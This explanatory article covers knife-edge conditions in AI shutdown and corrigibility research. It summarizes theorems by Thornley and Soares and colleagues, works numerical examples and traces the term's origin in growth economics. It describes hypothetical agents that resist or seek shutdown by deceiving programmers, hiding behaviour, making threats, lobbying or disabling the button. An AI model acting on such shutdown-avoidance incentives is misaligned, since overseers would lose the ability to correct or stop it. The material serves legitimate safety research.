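# Knife-edge solutions in AI safety and why they are hard to train

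## What is a knife-edge solution?

In AI safety, a knife-edge solution is a design that produces the wanted behaviour only when some quantity in it takes one exact value. Any error in that quantity, however small, brings back unsafe or useless behaviour. The standard example is shutdown, where engineers would like a system that neither resists being switched off nor tries to get itself switched off. The system may resist shutdown if continuing is worth slightly more to it than stopping, and may seek shutdown if continuing is worth slightly less. The two must be worth exactly the same for the system to have no reason to influence the decision.

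*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) applies the phrase to an agent that has no preference between a short "life" and a long one. Any improvement to the long life, or any worsening of the short one, makes the agent prefer the long life, and the opposite changes make it prefer the short one. Exact equality would be enough, but Thornley writes, "what we want is a knife edge. We'll rarely get it." He is summarizing two theorems about agents whose choices meet certain common standards of rationality.

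Ten years earlier, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) described the same dilemma for an agent that receives some utility for shutting down once its programmers press a button. The agent has an incentive to prevent the press if this utility is too low, and to bring it about if the utility is too high. An agent that cannot reach the button itself might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it.

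### Agents, utilities and training

Here, an agent is a system that takes actions in an environment, one step at a time. In *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024), the environment is in some state at each step, the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory (called a "life" in the paragraphs above), and its length is the time until shutdown.

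A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent can rarely be sure what its actions will lead to, so theorists usually assume that it chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An option with a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 9, so the agent chooses it over a guaranteed outcome worth 8. The probabilities are the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong.

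In his 2025 paper, Thornley uses "prefer" only to describe behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random. This definition leaves open whether anything in the agent resembles wanting.

Engineers train a modern AI system by choosing a reward, a number that scores what the system does during training. The training process then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers don't write the system's utility function directly. Preferences describe the trained agent, which is all that Thornley models, and they are distinct from the reward used in training. This distinction matters a lot for knife edges because an engineer can write an exact number into a reward function and still get an agent whose utilities are slightly off.

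### The shutdown problem and corrigibility

Thornley defines the shutdown problem by three conditions. The task is to design agents that

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

Many existing systems easily meet these conditions. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, does not know that people could switch it off and could do nothing about it if it did. The problem starts with agents that can interfere with shutdown. The competence condition rules out a machine that does nothing, which would satisfy the other two conditions. The knife edge comes from requiring that the agent neither prevent nor cause the button press, so it can err in either direction.

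Corrigibility is a broader idea. For Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown button because it shows the difficulties of corrigibility "in miniature", but they did not expect real systems to have one. A design could solve Thornley's problem without making the agent corrigible, for instance if the agent resisted every attempt to modify it but let itself be turned off.

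Usage is looser than these definitions. Soares and colleagues also listed five requirements for a utility function that handles the button properly, and Nayebi (2026) restates them as the definition of corrigibility. Anyone comparing claims about "corrigible" agents has to check which list each claim refers to.

Researchers also disagree about whether an agent that seeks its own shutdown has failed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because encouraging shutdown may not be bad in an agent whose actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Without that ban, the agent must value stopping at least as much as carrying on, with no upper limit on how much more it values stopping. Thorstad can drop the ban because his version applies only when the agent would cause an existential catastrophe. In ordinary use, the competence condition still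 sets an upper limit, because an agent that kept trying to get itself shut down would fail it.

### The term in growth economics

The phrase "knife edge" is older than AI safety. In 1939 the economist Roy Harrod published a theory built around a "warranted" rate of growth, at which producers find that they have invested the right amount and are content to go on as before. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Robert Solow took Harrod and Evsey Domar to be saying that an economy is at best balanced on a knife edge.

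In Solow's reconstruction, a unit of output always takes the same amount of capital, *a*, and people always save the same share of their income, *s*. The warranted rate is then *s/a*. The labour force grows at its own rate, *n*, and nothing in the model makes the two rates equal. In a made-up example, people save 12 percent of income and it takes 4 units of capital to produce a unit of output a year, so the warranted rate is 3 percent. If the labour force also grows at 3 percent, workers and machinery can stay fully employed. If it grows at 3.1 percent, the number of workers grows faster than the capital needed to employ them, and unemployment keeps rising. At 2.9 percent, a growing stock of machinery stands idle.

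Solow rejected the assumption that capital and labour combine only in fixed proportions, an assumption that had required the two rates to be equal. If firms can substitute one for the other, even within limits, "a whole zone" of labour-force growth rates leads to steady growth. If they can substitute as freely as in the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics, there is no knife edge.

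It is doubtful that Harrod's own theory had this knife edge. Halsmayer and Hoover (2013), in *Solow's Harrod*, trace the term to Solow and argue that Harrod did not assume fixed proportions and was concerned with a different problem. In Harrod's theory, if actual growth exceeds the warranted rate, firms' stocks run down. The firms conclude that they have invested too little and invest more, which pushes growth further above the warranted rate. Harrod himself protested in 1970, "I hope that we shall hear no more of the 'Harrod knife-edge'" (quoted in HET Website, *The Harrod-Domar Model*).

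The phrase "knife edge" can still refer to either Solow's exactness, where a parameter must have exactly the right value, or Harrod's instability, where a system that leaves its balance moves further and further from it, like a pencil stood on its point. In AI safety the term means exactness. An agent's payoff for stopping can be slightly wrong without drifting further from the right value.

### A formal definition

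Later growth theorists defined the metaphor mathematically. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, calls a condition on parameters knife-edge if the set of values that satisfy it "has an empty interior in the space of all possible values". For a single number, this means that the values satisfying the condition contain no interval, however short. For a pair of numbers, it means that they fill no area. For example, the pairs that give stopping and carrying on equal utility form a line in the plane of possible pairs, and a line has no area.

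It follows, in cases like these, that a random error ruins the design almost surely. If the error comes from any smooth distribution, the probability of landing on one exact point, or one exact line, is zero. (Strictly, an empty interior does not guarantee this. The irrational numbers contain no interval either, and a number drawn at random is almost surely irrational. But no one has proposed a shutdown design that works at all the irrational payoffs.)

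Growiec's example is the equation dX/dt = αX^φ, where X might be a stock of capital or of knowledge. If φ is exactly 1, X grows at a constant percentage rate forever. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite in finite time. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero. Growiec adds that no real data could rule out a small enough deviation from 1, so an economist who needs φ to be exactly 1 has to assume it. Similarly, an engineer who has measured an agent's preferences with finite precision could not rule out a small enough deviation from the exact preferences required.

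Bugajewski and Maćkowiak (2015) judged earlier results on knife-edge conditions to be unclear and incorrect, and set out to repair them. This is a reason to be cautious about the theorems in this literature, but the definition does not depend on them.

A small deviation from a knife-edge value can take a long time to matter. In Growiec's equation, if X starts at 1 and α is 0.02, growth begins at 2 percent a year. With φ at 1.01 instead of 1, X becomes infinite, but only after 5,000 years. For an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, a small difference matters immediately. If stopping has a utility of 10 and carrying on has a utility of 10.001, and there is no penalty for meddling with the button, the agent meddles, just as it would if carrying on had a utility of 1,000.

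### Four kinds of condition

Tolerance is the range of error within which an agent still behaves as wanted. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility from carrying on and *p* from stopping. If it leaves its stop button alone, its programmers press the button with probability one half. The agent can lower this probability to 0 or raise it to 1, but either intervention lowers its utility by *c*. Preventing the press therefore changes its expected utility by ½(10 − *p*) − *c*, and causing the press changes it by ½(*p* − 10) − *c*. The agent gains nothing by interfering as long as *p* is within 2*c* of 10, so the tolerance depends on *c*.

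Now suppose the training target is *p* = 10, and the result misses it by a random amount that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Condition | Set-up | Values of *p* that work | Chance of hitting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact point | Interfering is free | 10 only | 0 |
| Narrow interval | Interfering costs 0.005 | 9.99 to 10.01 | About 0.8% |
| Wide interval | Interfering costs 1.5 | 7 to 13 | About 99.7% |
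| One-sided | Interfering is free, but causing the press does not count as a failure | 10 and above | 50%, or about 99.9% if training aims at 13 |

Only the exact point is a knife edge in the strict sense. The narrow interval is also hard to hit, since about 124 training runs in 125 would miss it, but better engineering helps. Halving the error roughly doubles the chance of hitting the interval, and measuring *p* finely enough lets developers tell a successful run from a failure. Neither helps with the exact point, where the chance stays at zero for any error, however small.

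The width of the interval in this example depends entirely on how much the agent loses by interfering, which the designer may not control. A more capable agent would presumably find ways to interfere that lose it less, and as that loss shrinks, the interval narrows toward 10. A designer who wants the agent to refuse to interfere however small the loss must again hit exactly 10.

A one-sided condition is easy to meet because developers don't have to aim at its threshold. If they aim for *p* = 15, a miss large enough to cross the threshold would happen less than once in a million runs. People can still mistake the condition for a knife edge because behaviour flips sharply at the threshold.

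### Indifference and preferential gaps

So far, the agent has assigned a utility to every option. Such an agent can lack a preference between two options only if their utilities are exactly equal. This is called indifference, and any improvement to either option makes the agent prefer that option.

Thornley uses ice cream to explain another way to lack a preference. On Monday he chooses at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday the shop has chocolate chips, and he chooses at random between pistachio and mint choc chip. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he reliably takes mint choc chip over plain mint. So he prefers mint choc chip to mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after some improvement or worsening of one of the options. An agent with at least one such gap has incomplete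 preferences.

No utility function can represent these choices. Pistachio would need the same number as both mint and mint choc chip, but mint choc chip would need a higher number than mint. Thornley considers this a defect of utility functions, since people make choices like these all the time. That is hard to dispute under his behavioural definition of preference, because an agent can choose at random on two days and reliably on the third.

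A preferential gap can therefore survive some improvement or worsening of an option, while indifference cannot. It may survive only limited changes. Thornley admits that he would choose the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint. For shutdown, he proposes an agent with a much wider gap, whose lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths would survive improvements and worsenings of any size.

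## Why is an agent neutral about shutdown only at an exact balance?

An agent that ranks all outcomes on a single scale has a reason to influence its shutdown unless it ranks stopping and carrying on equally. Soares and colleagues proved a version of this for agents that maximize expected utility, and Thornley extended it to agents that meet weaker conditions. How far from equal the two options can be before the agent acts depends on how much it would lose by manipulating the shutdown button.

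### The payoff for shutting down

In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function for the agent's ordinary work, and they have the button because this function may contain mistakes. They add a second function that assigns a high value if the agent shuts down after a press and a low value if it does anything else. The agent follows the first function if the button isn't pressed and the second if it is.

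In the second function alone, only the order of the two payoffs matters, so an agent that gets 10 for shutting down and 0 for refusing behaves just like one that gets 1,000 and 0. The size of the payoff starts to matter once the programmers join the two functions, because the agent can then compare what it gets for shutting down with what it would get from its work. This comparison is why the balance must be exact.

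The first of their theorems concerns an action that makes a press less likely but sets back the agent's work, such as deceiving the programmers. The agent takes this action whenever the shutdown payoff is below

*v* − (*q*/δ)χ,

where *v* is what the agent expects from its work after manipulating the programmers, χ is the cost to that work, *q* is the chance that the button would have stayed unpressed anyway, and δ is the amount by which the manipulation raises that chance. The reasoning is simple bookkeeping. With probability *q* the agent would have kept working in any case, and there the manipulation just costs it χ. With probability δ the manipulation saves it from shutdown, and there it gets *v* instead of the shutdown payoff. A second theorem mirrors the first: above some higher threshold, the agent pays a cost to get the button pressed.

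The theorems leave room for a solution, because a payoff between the two thresholds removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues identify one that works in their model, the most utility the agent could get from its work if nobody pressed the button. They add in a footnote that the less utility the agent loses by manipulating, the closer the payoff must be to this value. They then examine utility indifference, which adjusts the payoff so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

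The definition of the action also covers behavior that is neither manipulative nor wrong. For example, an agent might work to make a new subordinate system easy to shut down, and this might make the agent's programmers less inclined to press the button.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's theorems rest on weaker assumptions than expected utility maximization, which makes the dilemma harder to escape with an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility. The theorems are about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible trajectories with a probability attached to each. In the first theorem, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press.

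| Assumption | In ordinary words | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | All three |
| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | All three |
| Backward Induction | The agent looks at least one step ahead and judges its actions by what it predicts will follow | First |
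| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Between two otherwise identical trajectories, the agent doesn't care in which one it tried to manipulate the button | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If the agent is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it | First |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y if, and only if, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | First |
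| Completeness | The agent has no preferential gaps, so any lack of preference is indifference | Second and Third |
| Pareto Indifference | The agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time | Third |

The First Theorem shows that an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to carry on, and to get the button pressed if it prefers to be shut down.

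Suppose an agent prefers to carry on rather than be shut down. It has three possible actions at the button, so "pressed" and "unpressed" each have three versions, which differ only in the action the agent took. The agent doesn't care about that difference, so it finds the three versions of "pressed" equally good, and likewise the three versions of "unpressed". By transitivity, it prefers every version of "unpressed" to every version of "pressed". The three actions then differ only in how likely they make a press. Trying to prevent the press makes the preferred outcome most likely, so by Better Chances the agent prefers this action to the other two. The same argument in reverse applies to an agent that prefers to be shut down.

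This proof holds however strong the preference is, and it doesn't assume completeness. If the agent has no preference between carrying on and being shut down, whether because of indifference or a preferential gap, then Better Chances implies that it has no preference among the three lotteries.

The Second Theorem, which assumes completeness, implies that a useful agent would rarely lack such a preference. If a complete and transitive agent lacks a preference between two lotteries, then whenever it prefers a third lottery to one of them, it also prefers that lottery to the other. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory and, for a given length, prefers more facts to fewer. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long trajectory. Of the 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one, at most 6 are ties,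 so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

The largest possible share of ties shrinks as the agent distinguishes more levels of success. With 100 levels instead of 6, at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs could be ties. This counts possible pairs, and an agent might encounter some of them much more often than others. Thornley calls the example "unduly precise", since a useful agent only has to prefer more facts generally. But a useful agent still has to distinguish between many outcomes of the same length, and under these assumptions, doing so also gives it many preferences between outcomes of different lengths. Thornley drops completeness in a later proposal for this reason.

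The Third Theorem concerns whether an agent would manipulate the button even though doing so takes time and energy it could spend on its goals. Thornley argues that this depends on how patient the agent is, meaning how readily it gives up utility now for more utility later. Suppose that the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that an idle step before shutdown makes no difference to it. Then it prefers finding nothing now and 101 facts at the next step over finding 50 facts now and being shut down before the next step, so it will give up 50 facts to avoid shutdown.

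A more patient agent will give up more to reach the next step. To illustrate, suppose the agent values a fact discovered at the next step at a fraction γ of the value of one discovered now. It will give up anything less than 101γ facts to reach the next step, which is about 50 facts if γ is 0.5 and about 91 if γ is 0.9. An agent with γ below about 0.495 wouldn't make the trade in Thornley's example, but an agent that impatient would be little use for anything that takes time.

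The general proof also covers an agent that is exactly balanced between a trajectory that continues and one that stops. An agent that is at all patient would make some sacrifice now for a larger gain later. Adding this trade to the continuing trajectory makes it strictly better than stopping, so the agent will make the sacrifice to avoid shutdown. If the trade is instead an early gain followed by a large enough loss, continuing becomes worse than stopping, and the agent will give up the early gain to be shut down. Because the sacrifice in the first trade brings a later gain as well as survival, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent would make a sacrifice for survival alone. It does show that being neutral between one pair of trajectories doesn't make the agent neutral between neighbouring pairs.

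An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one condition of each theorem that would otherwise apply to it. For each condition, Thornley asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether this would help keep the agent shutdownable. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't plan even one step ahead. Thornley regards Better Chances as a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. Engineers might be able to train useful agents that violate transitivity, but it's hard to see how this would keep them shutdownable. They could also make an agent impatient by giving lower rewards for later results, but the more impatient it is, the less useful it becomes. On a first look, Thornley found no condition for which the answer to both questions was clearly yes.

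### How cost gives the edge its width

For an agent that could move the chance of a press from one half to 0 or 1, the tolerance was twice the utility lost by interfering. The following constructed example allows other probabilities, again for an agent that maximizes expected utility. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability *g*. Trying to prevent the press lowers this probability to *f*, and trying to cause the press raises it to *h*. Either attempt reduces the agent's utility by *c*. *D* is the utility of carrying on minus the utility of being shut down, and the utility of being shut down is set to zero.

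The three actions then have these expected utilities:

- leaving the button alone: (1 − *g*)*D*
- preventing the press: (1 − *f*)*D* − *c*
- causing the press: (1 − *h*)*D* − *c*

Leaving the button alone is at least as good as preventing the press if (*g* − *f*)*D* is no more than *c*. It is at least as good as causing the press if (*h* − *g*)*D* is no less than −*c*. So leaving the button alone is best exactly when

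−*c*/(*h* − *g*) ≤ *D* ≤ *c*/(*g* − *f*).

Suppose *g* is 0.5, *f* is 0.1, *h* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.01. The limits are then ±0.01/0.4, so *D* can be anywhere between −0.025 and 0.025. If *c* is zero, the band shrinks to the single point *D* = 0. At that point all three actions have the same expected utility, so the agent might take any of them. A positive *c* both allows some error in *D* and gives an agent inside the band a reason to leave the button alone.

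| Constructed case | *g* | *f* | *h* | *c* | Values of *D* that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap manipulation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.025 to 0.025 |
| Expensive manipulation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Free manipulation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 only |
| Press very unlikely | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | about −0.01 to 1 |
| Press almost certain | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | −1 to about 0.01 |

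The last two rows show that the band can be lopsided. When a press is very unlikely, the agent gains little by preventing it, so it can have a fairly strong preference for carrying on and still not interfere. When people are about to press the button, which is when it is most needed, the agent gains almost the whole of *D* by preventing the press, and the upper limit falls to about a hundredth of what it was.

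It also matters when the agent bears the loss from manipulation. In the model of Soares and colleagues, manipulation sets back the agent's work, which matters to the agent only if nobody presses the button. An agent that gets itself shut down therefore mostly avoids the loss. With the numbers from the first row of the table, the model's thresholds allow *D* to lie between −0.0025 and 0.0225. The negative side, which guards against seeking shutdown, is ten times narrower than in the simpler model.

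A band of fixed width becomes harder to hit as the value of carrying on rises. Suppose training can make the value of stopping match the value of carrying on to within 1 percent. If carrying on is worth 1, the error is at most 0.01, well inside the band of plus or minus 0.025. If carrying on is worth 100 and the agent still loses only 0.01 by manipulating, the error can be as large as 1, which is 40 times the limit. Multiplying every utility by 100, including the loss from manipulation, would widen the band by the same factor, so the error would still fit inside it.

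Patience raises the stakes in this way. Suppose the agent will discover one fact at every future step until someone shuts it down, and again values each step's facts at a fraction γ of the previous step's. Carrying on is then worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 if γ is 0.9, 99 if γ is 0.99, and 999 if γ is 0.999. A designer who believes that γ is 0.99 might set the payoff for shutdown at 99. If γ is really 0.991, carrying on is worth about 110, so *D* is about 11. An error of 0.001 in the designer's estimate of γ has made *D* more than 400 times the limit.

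### Training an aversion to manipulation

So far we have assumed that the agent doesn't object to manipulating the button, only to the utility it loses by doing so. This is the assumption an engineer would most naturally challenge. If training could make the agent dislike manipulation for its own sake, the dislike would act like a larger *c*. An aversion worth 10 units of utility would widen the band in the first row of the table from ±0.025 to about ±25, and the balance would not need to be very precise.

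Thornley doubts that engineers could be confident they had instilled such an aversion, for two reasons. The first is that the aversion might not be general enough. He imagines training an agent by giving it less reward when it blocks someone's access to the button, until it stops doing so. But a capable agent could prevent a press in many other ways. It could hide the behaviour that would make people want to press the button, talk them out of it with misleading arguments, make threats, get other agents to block the button, or build a decoy. Engineers could train against each of these and still not know whether the agent had acquired a general aversion or a list of specific ones. A list is a real possibility because no simple formula determines which actions count as manipulation.

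In the constructed example, each method of manipulation has its own utility loss, and the agent can choose among them. Training that raises the loss for nine methods does nothing if a tenth is equally effective and still has a loss of 0.01. The width of the band is set by the effective method with the smallest loss. This problem is worse with a patient agent, which, by the Third Theorem, may be willing to give up a lot of utility to find that tenth method. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) gives a related theorem about agents that avoid shutdown in situations unlike those in training.

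His second worry is that the aversion might be too weak. It might outweigh everything the agent could gain in training, then fail in deployment when the agent finds an opportunity of unprecedented value. An aversion worth 10 keeps the agent away from the button when *D* is 5, but not when *D* is 5,000. Nobody can currently inspect a system and measure how strong its aversions are, so engineers wouldn't know at what value of *D* the aversion would fail.

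Soares and colleagues object to using penalties at all, because a penalty for deceiving the programmers gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They think something has already gone wrong if an agent runs this search, even if it finds nothing. They compare penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Their objection is a reason to prefer a better design if one is available, but it doesn't show that a strong penalty would fail.

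Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to make the aversion big enough by construction. It gives the agent five utilities, four for safety and one for its task. It caps the task utility and weights the safety utilities so heavily that no gain from the task can make up for a breach of safety. In the one-step version, the chance of a failure is at most a constant times the total error in learning and planning, and the constant shrinks as the safety margins grow. Small errors therefore do only a little harm, which is the opposite of a knife edge.

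The ceiling directly addresses the worry about strength, because an opportunity worth 5,000 can't arise. The worry about generality remains, because the bound assumes that the learned utility stays within a fixed distance of the intended one in every possible history. That assumption could fail in a history that includes a method of manipulation the training didn't anticipate. Nayebi also proves that no single reward signal can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a certain class of environments, and presents this as a generalization of their results. But his environments include an action that lets the agent replace its own reward with a much larger one, so this theorem isn't about balance.

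### What changes when someone asks

In June 2026 Thorstad raised a different objection to the First Theorem. He reads it as a claim about unconditional preferences, so it describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, whereas the worry about catastrophe concerns agents that ignore a request. He illustrates the distinction with his dog, who sometimes picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it, but a conditional preference for dropping it if Thorstad asks, and he drops it when asked.

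Thorstad adds a step to the model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. A request can change the agent's beliefs. The agent learns that the button is now more likely to be pressed and that someone thinks carrying on could end badly. He expects many agents to become shutdown-seeking in response, because even a small chance of catastrophe matters a lot.

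A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose carrying on is worth 1 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to a catastrophe, and being shut down is worth 0. The agent at first puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, so *D* is about 0.9. After an urgent request, it raises its estimate to 1 in 100, and *D* falls to about −9. The First Theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will try to get the button pressed.

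An agent may also care about the request itself. If it cares about respecting people's wishes, it will prefer helping to resisting when someone asks it to stop. This preference violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, but engineers haven't had to train the agent against each way of interfering with a button, because its aversion comes from a broader concern for what people want. Thorstad therefore thinks that Thornley's doubts about training a specific aversion matter only if we already assume that the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop.

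His point about beliefs can be extended to agents that nobody has yet asked to shut down. Thornley stipulates that the agent's choice doesn't affect what is likely to happen if the button stays unpressed. This fails if people press the button mainly when something is about to go wrong, because an agent that blocks the button keeps running in just those cases. Suppose people foresee a disaster with probability 0.1 and press the button only then. Carrying on is worth 1 without a disaster and −20 with one, and shutdown is again worth 0. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.9, blocking it has −1.1, and getting it pressed for certain has 0. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, even though manipulating it carries no penalty. This doesn't require an exact balance, since the agent would do the same if any of these utilities were somewhat different.

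Together, these arguments block the inference from "the agent would rather carry on" to "the agent will resist when people ask it to stop because of a catastrophe". Reaching that conclusion requires a further assumption about what the agent believes or cares about. Thorstad says that people who want to reach it would have to assume, and defend, that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. He grants that full alignment, meaning an agent that always does what people want, may be hard, but he compares an agent that falls short of this to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants and still isn't a danger to him.

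An agent that cares little about human wishes is still neutral about shutdown only at an exact balance. Both of the constructed examples above depend on the agent counting the disaster as a loss. If a disaster for people makes no difference to its goals, it learns from a request to stop only that a press is coming, so the request makes it more likely to resist. With *f* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.01, for example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the upper limit on *D* from 0.025 to about 0.011.

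The objection is also weaker for ordinary shutdowns. In the catastrophes that Thorstad has in mind, the system learns something alarming from a shutdown request. When a company only wants to replace a working system with a newer one, the request may barely change what the system expects from carrying on. The system's behaviour then depends on how much weight it gives to being asked. This weight doesn't need an exact value, since any amount above what the system would gain by resisting is enough. But the theorems provide no reason to expect that the system will give the request that weight.

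## Can a compensating payment hold the balance?

A compensating payment can hold the balance exactly if the agent calculates it from the same estimates it uses to choose its actions. A payment that designers fix in advance becomes too large or too small when the agent's prospects change. Even an exact payment only makes the agent indifferent to whether people press the button. It gives the agent no reason to keep the button working, and a tiny side benefit can lead it to disable the button.

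### Fixed payoffs

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is worth 1 throughout. By default, people press the button at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

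This agent lobbies for delay because it earns less after the press. Holtman then tried seven values, from 0.5 to 3.5, for an electric car built after the press. Below 2 the agent lobbied for a later press, above 2 it lobbied for an earlier one, and at 2 it didn't lobby. Since these values are half a unit apart, they don't show how narrow the safe range is. The agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2, for each lobbying action, which moves the press by 0.6 of a step. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting, lobbying should not be worthwhile when an electric car is worth between about 1.7 and 2.3.

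The right value also depends on the factory. If a new assembly line let the agent build 20 petrol cars per step but still only ten electric ones, an electric car would have to be worth 4 after the press. Designers would have to know this before they started the agent. They can't safely wait until people press the button to choose the value because, as Holtman points out, the agent could then lobby over that choice too.

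Designers could err towards a larger payment, but the system might then shut down when it should keep working. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a system that has a correct reward function with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.1. A large reward for shutting down would make both versions shut down, so even the correct one would do no work.

A fixed payoff can also exist without anyone choosing it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run, and some related agents. The probabilities such an agent assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. They prove that the agent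 behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step.

Nobody wrote this 0 into the agent, but the agent's behaviour depends on whether its rewards fall above or below it. Martin and colleagues prove that a version of the agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and chooses it, when it can, if they are all negative. A designer could therefore reverse the agent's behaviour by subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards between 0 and 1 became rewards between −1 and 0. For example, an agent that had received 0.6 a step would now receive −0.4, while death would still give 0.

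Adding the same constant to every reward changes the agent's behavior here because the payoff for death stays at 0. Normally the constant makes no difference, because it raises or lowers all options equally, and the agent would behave as before if the designer shifted the payoff for death too. If rewards can be positive or negative, an agent choosing between certain death and carrying on would be neutral only if the total reward it expected from carrying on were exactly 0. The same is true of any agent whose rewards stop when it shuts down.

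### Utility indifference

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed compensation that changes with the agent's prospects. As Carey summarizes it, a system that shuts down should receive whatever it expects it would have received by continuing to run. Armstrong called this utility indifference, and Soares and colleagues studied it in their shutdown model.

Call that model's two utility functions *U*<sub>N</sub>, for ordinary work, and *U*<sub>S</sub>, for shutting down after a press. Utility indifference adds a correction to *U*<sub>S</sub>, which depends on the action *a* that the agent took beforehand:

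*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed; *a*]

E stands for expected value. Given that the agent took action *a*, the correction is the value it would expect from its work if the button is not pressed, minus the value it would expect from shutting down if the button is pressed.

Write *N* for the first of these expectations, *S* for the second, and *p* for the chance of a press after action *a*. The expected utility of *a* is then

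(1 − *p*)*N* + *p*(*S* + *N* − *S*) = *N*.

The chance of a press no longer affects how the agent ranks actions. If two actions have the same *N*, the agent is indifferent between them, even if one makes a press certain and the other makes it impossible. The agent won't change the chance of a press if doing so lowers *N* at all.

The correction depends only on the action the agent took before the press, so it gives the agent no reason to keep running afterward. Suppose carrying on is worth 100 and, after a press, *U*<sub>S</sub> gives 10 for shutting down and 0 for refusing. The correction is 100 − 10 = 90. The agent therefore shuts down, because it gets 100 for doing so and only 90 for refusing. If its work later becomes worth 130, the correction automatically rises to 120.

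### Errors in the correction

Now suppose that the correction is too large by a constructed error *e*. The expected utility of an action becomes

(1 − *p*)*N* + *p*(*N* + *e*) = *N* + *pe*,

so the agent gains *e* times any rise in the chance of a press. If *e* is 1, on a scale where carrying on is worth 100, and some action would raise the chance by 0.4, the agent will give up as much as 0.4 units of ordinary utility to take that action. If *e* is −1, it will give up as much to lower the chance by 0.4. Whether an error of 1 percent actually leads to interference depends, as with any imbalance, on what interfering costs the agent.

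Holtman ran a case of this kind by deliberately multiplying his own version of the correction by 0.9. The agent never lobbied with the full correction, but it lobbied twice for a later press with the reduced one.

An error can also differ from one action to another. Suppose a separate program's estimate of the correction is accurate for the agent's usual plan but 10 too high for an unusual one. The usual plan is worth 100 and the unusual one 97, and people press the button half the time under either plan. The agent values the unusual plan at 97 + ½ × 10 = 102, so it picks the worse plan. Under that plan, it will also give up as much as 4 in value to raise the chance of a press by 0.4. An agent with thousands of plans to choose from will tend to pick one whose estimated correction is too high, so the error that affects its behaviour may be much larger than the program's average error.

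Some errors cancel, though. Suppose the agent believes its work is worth 120 when it is really worth 100. If it uses 120 both to choose its actions and to calculate the correction, it expects 120 whether or not the button is pressed. The overestimate may make the agent worse at its work, but it gives the agent a reason to touch the button only if the agent uses different values for the two purposes.

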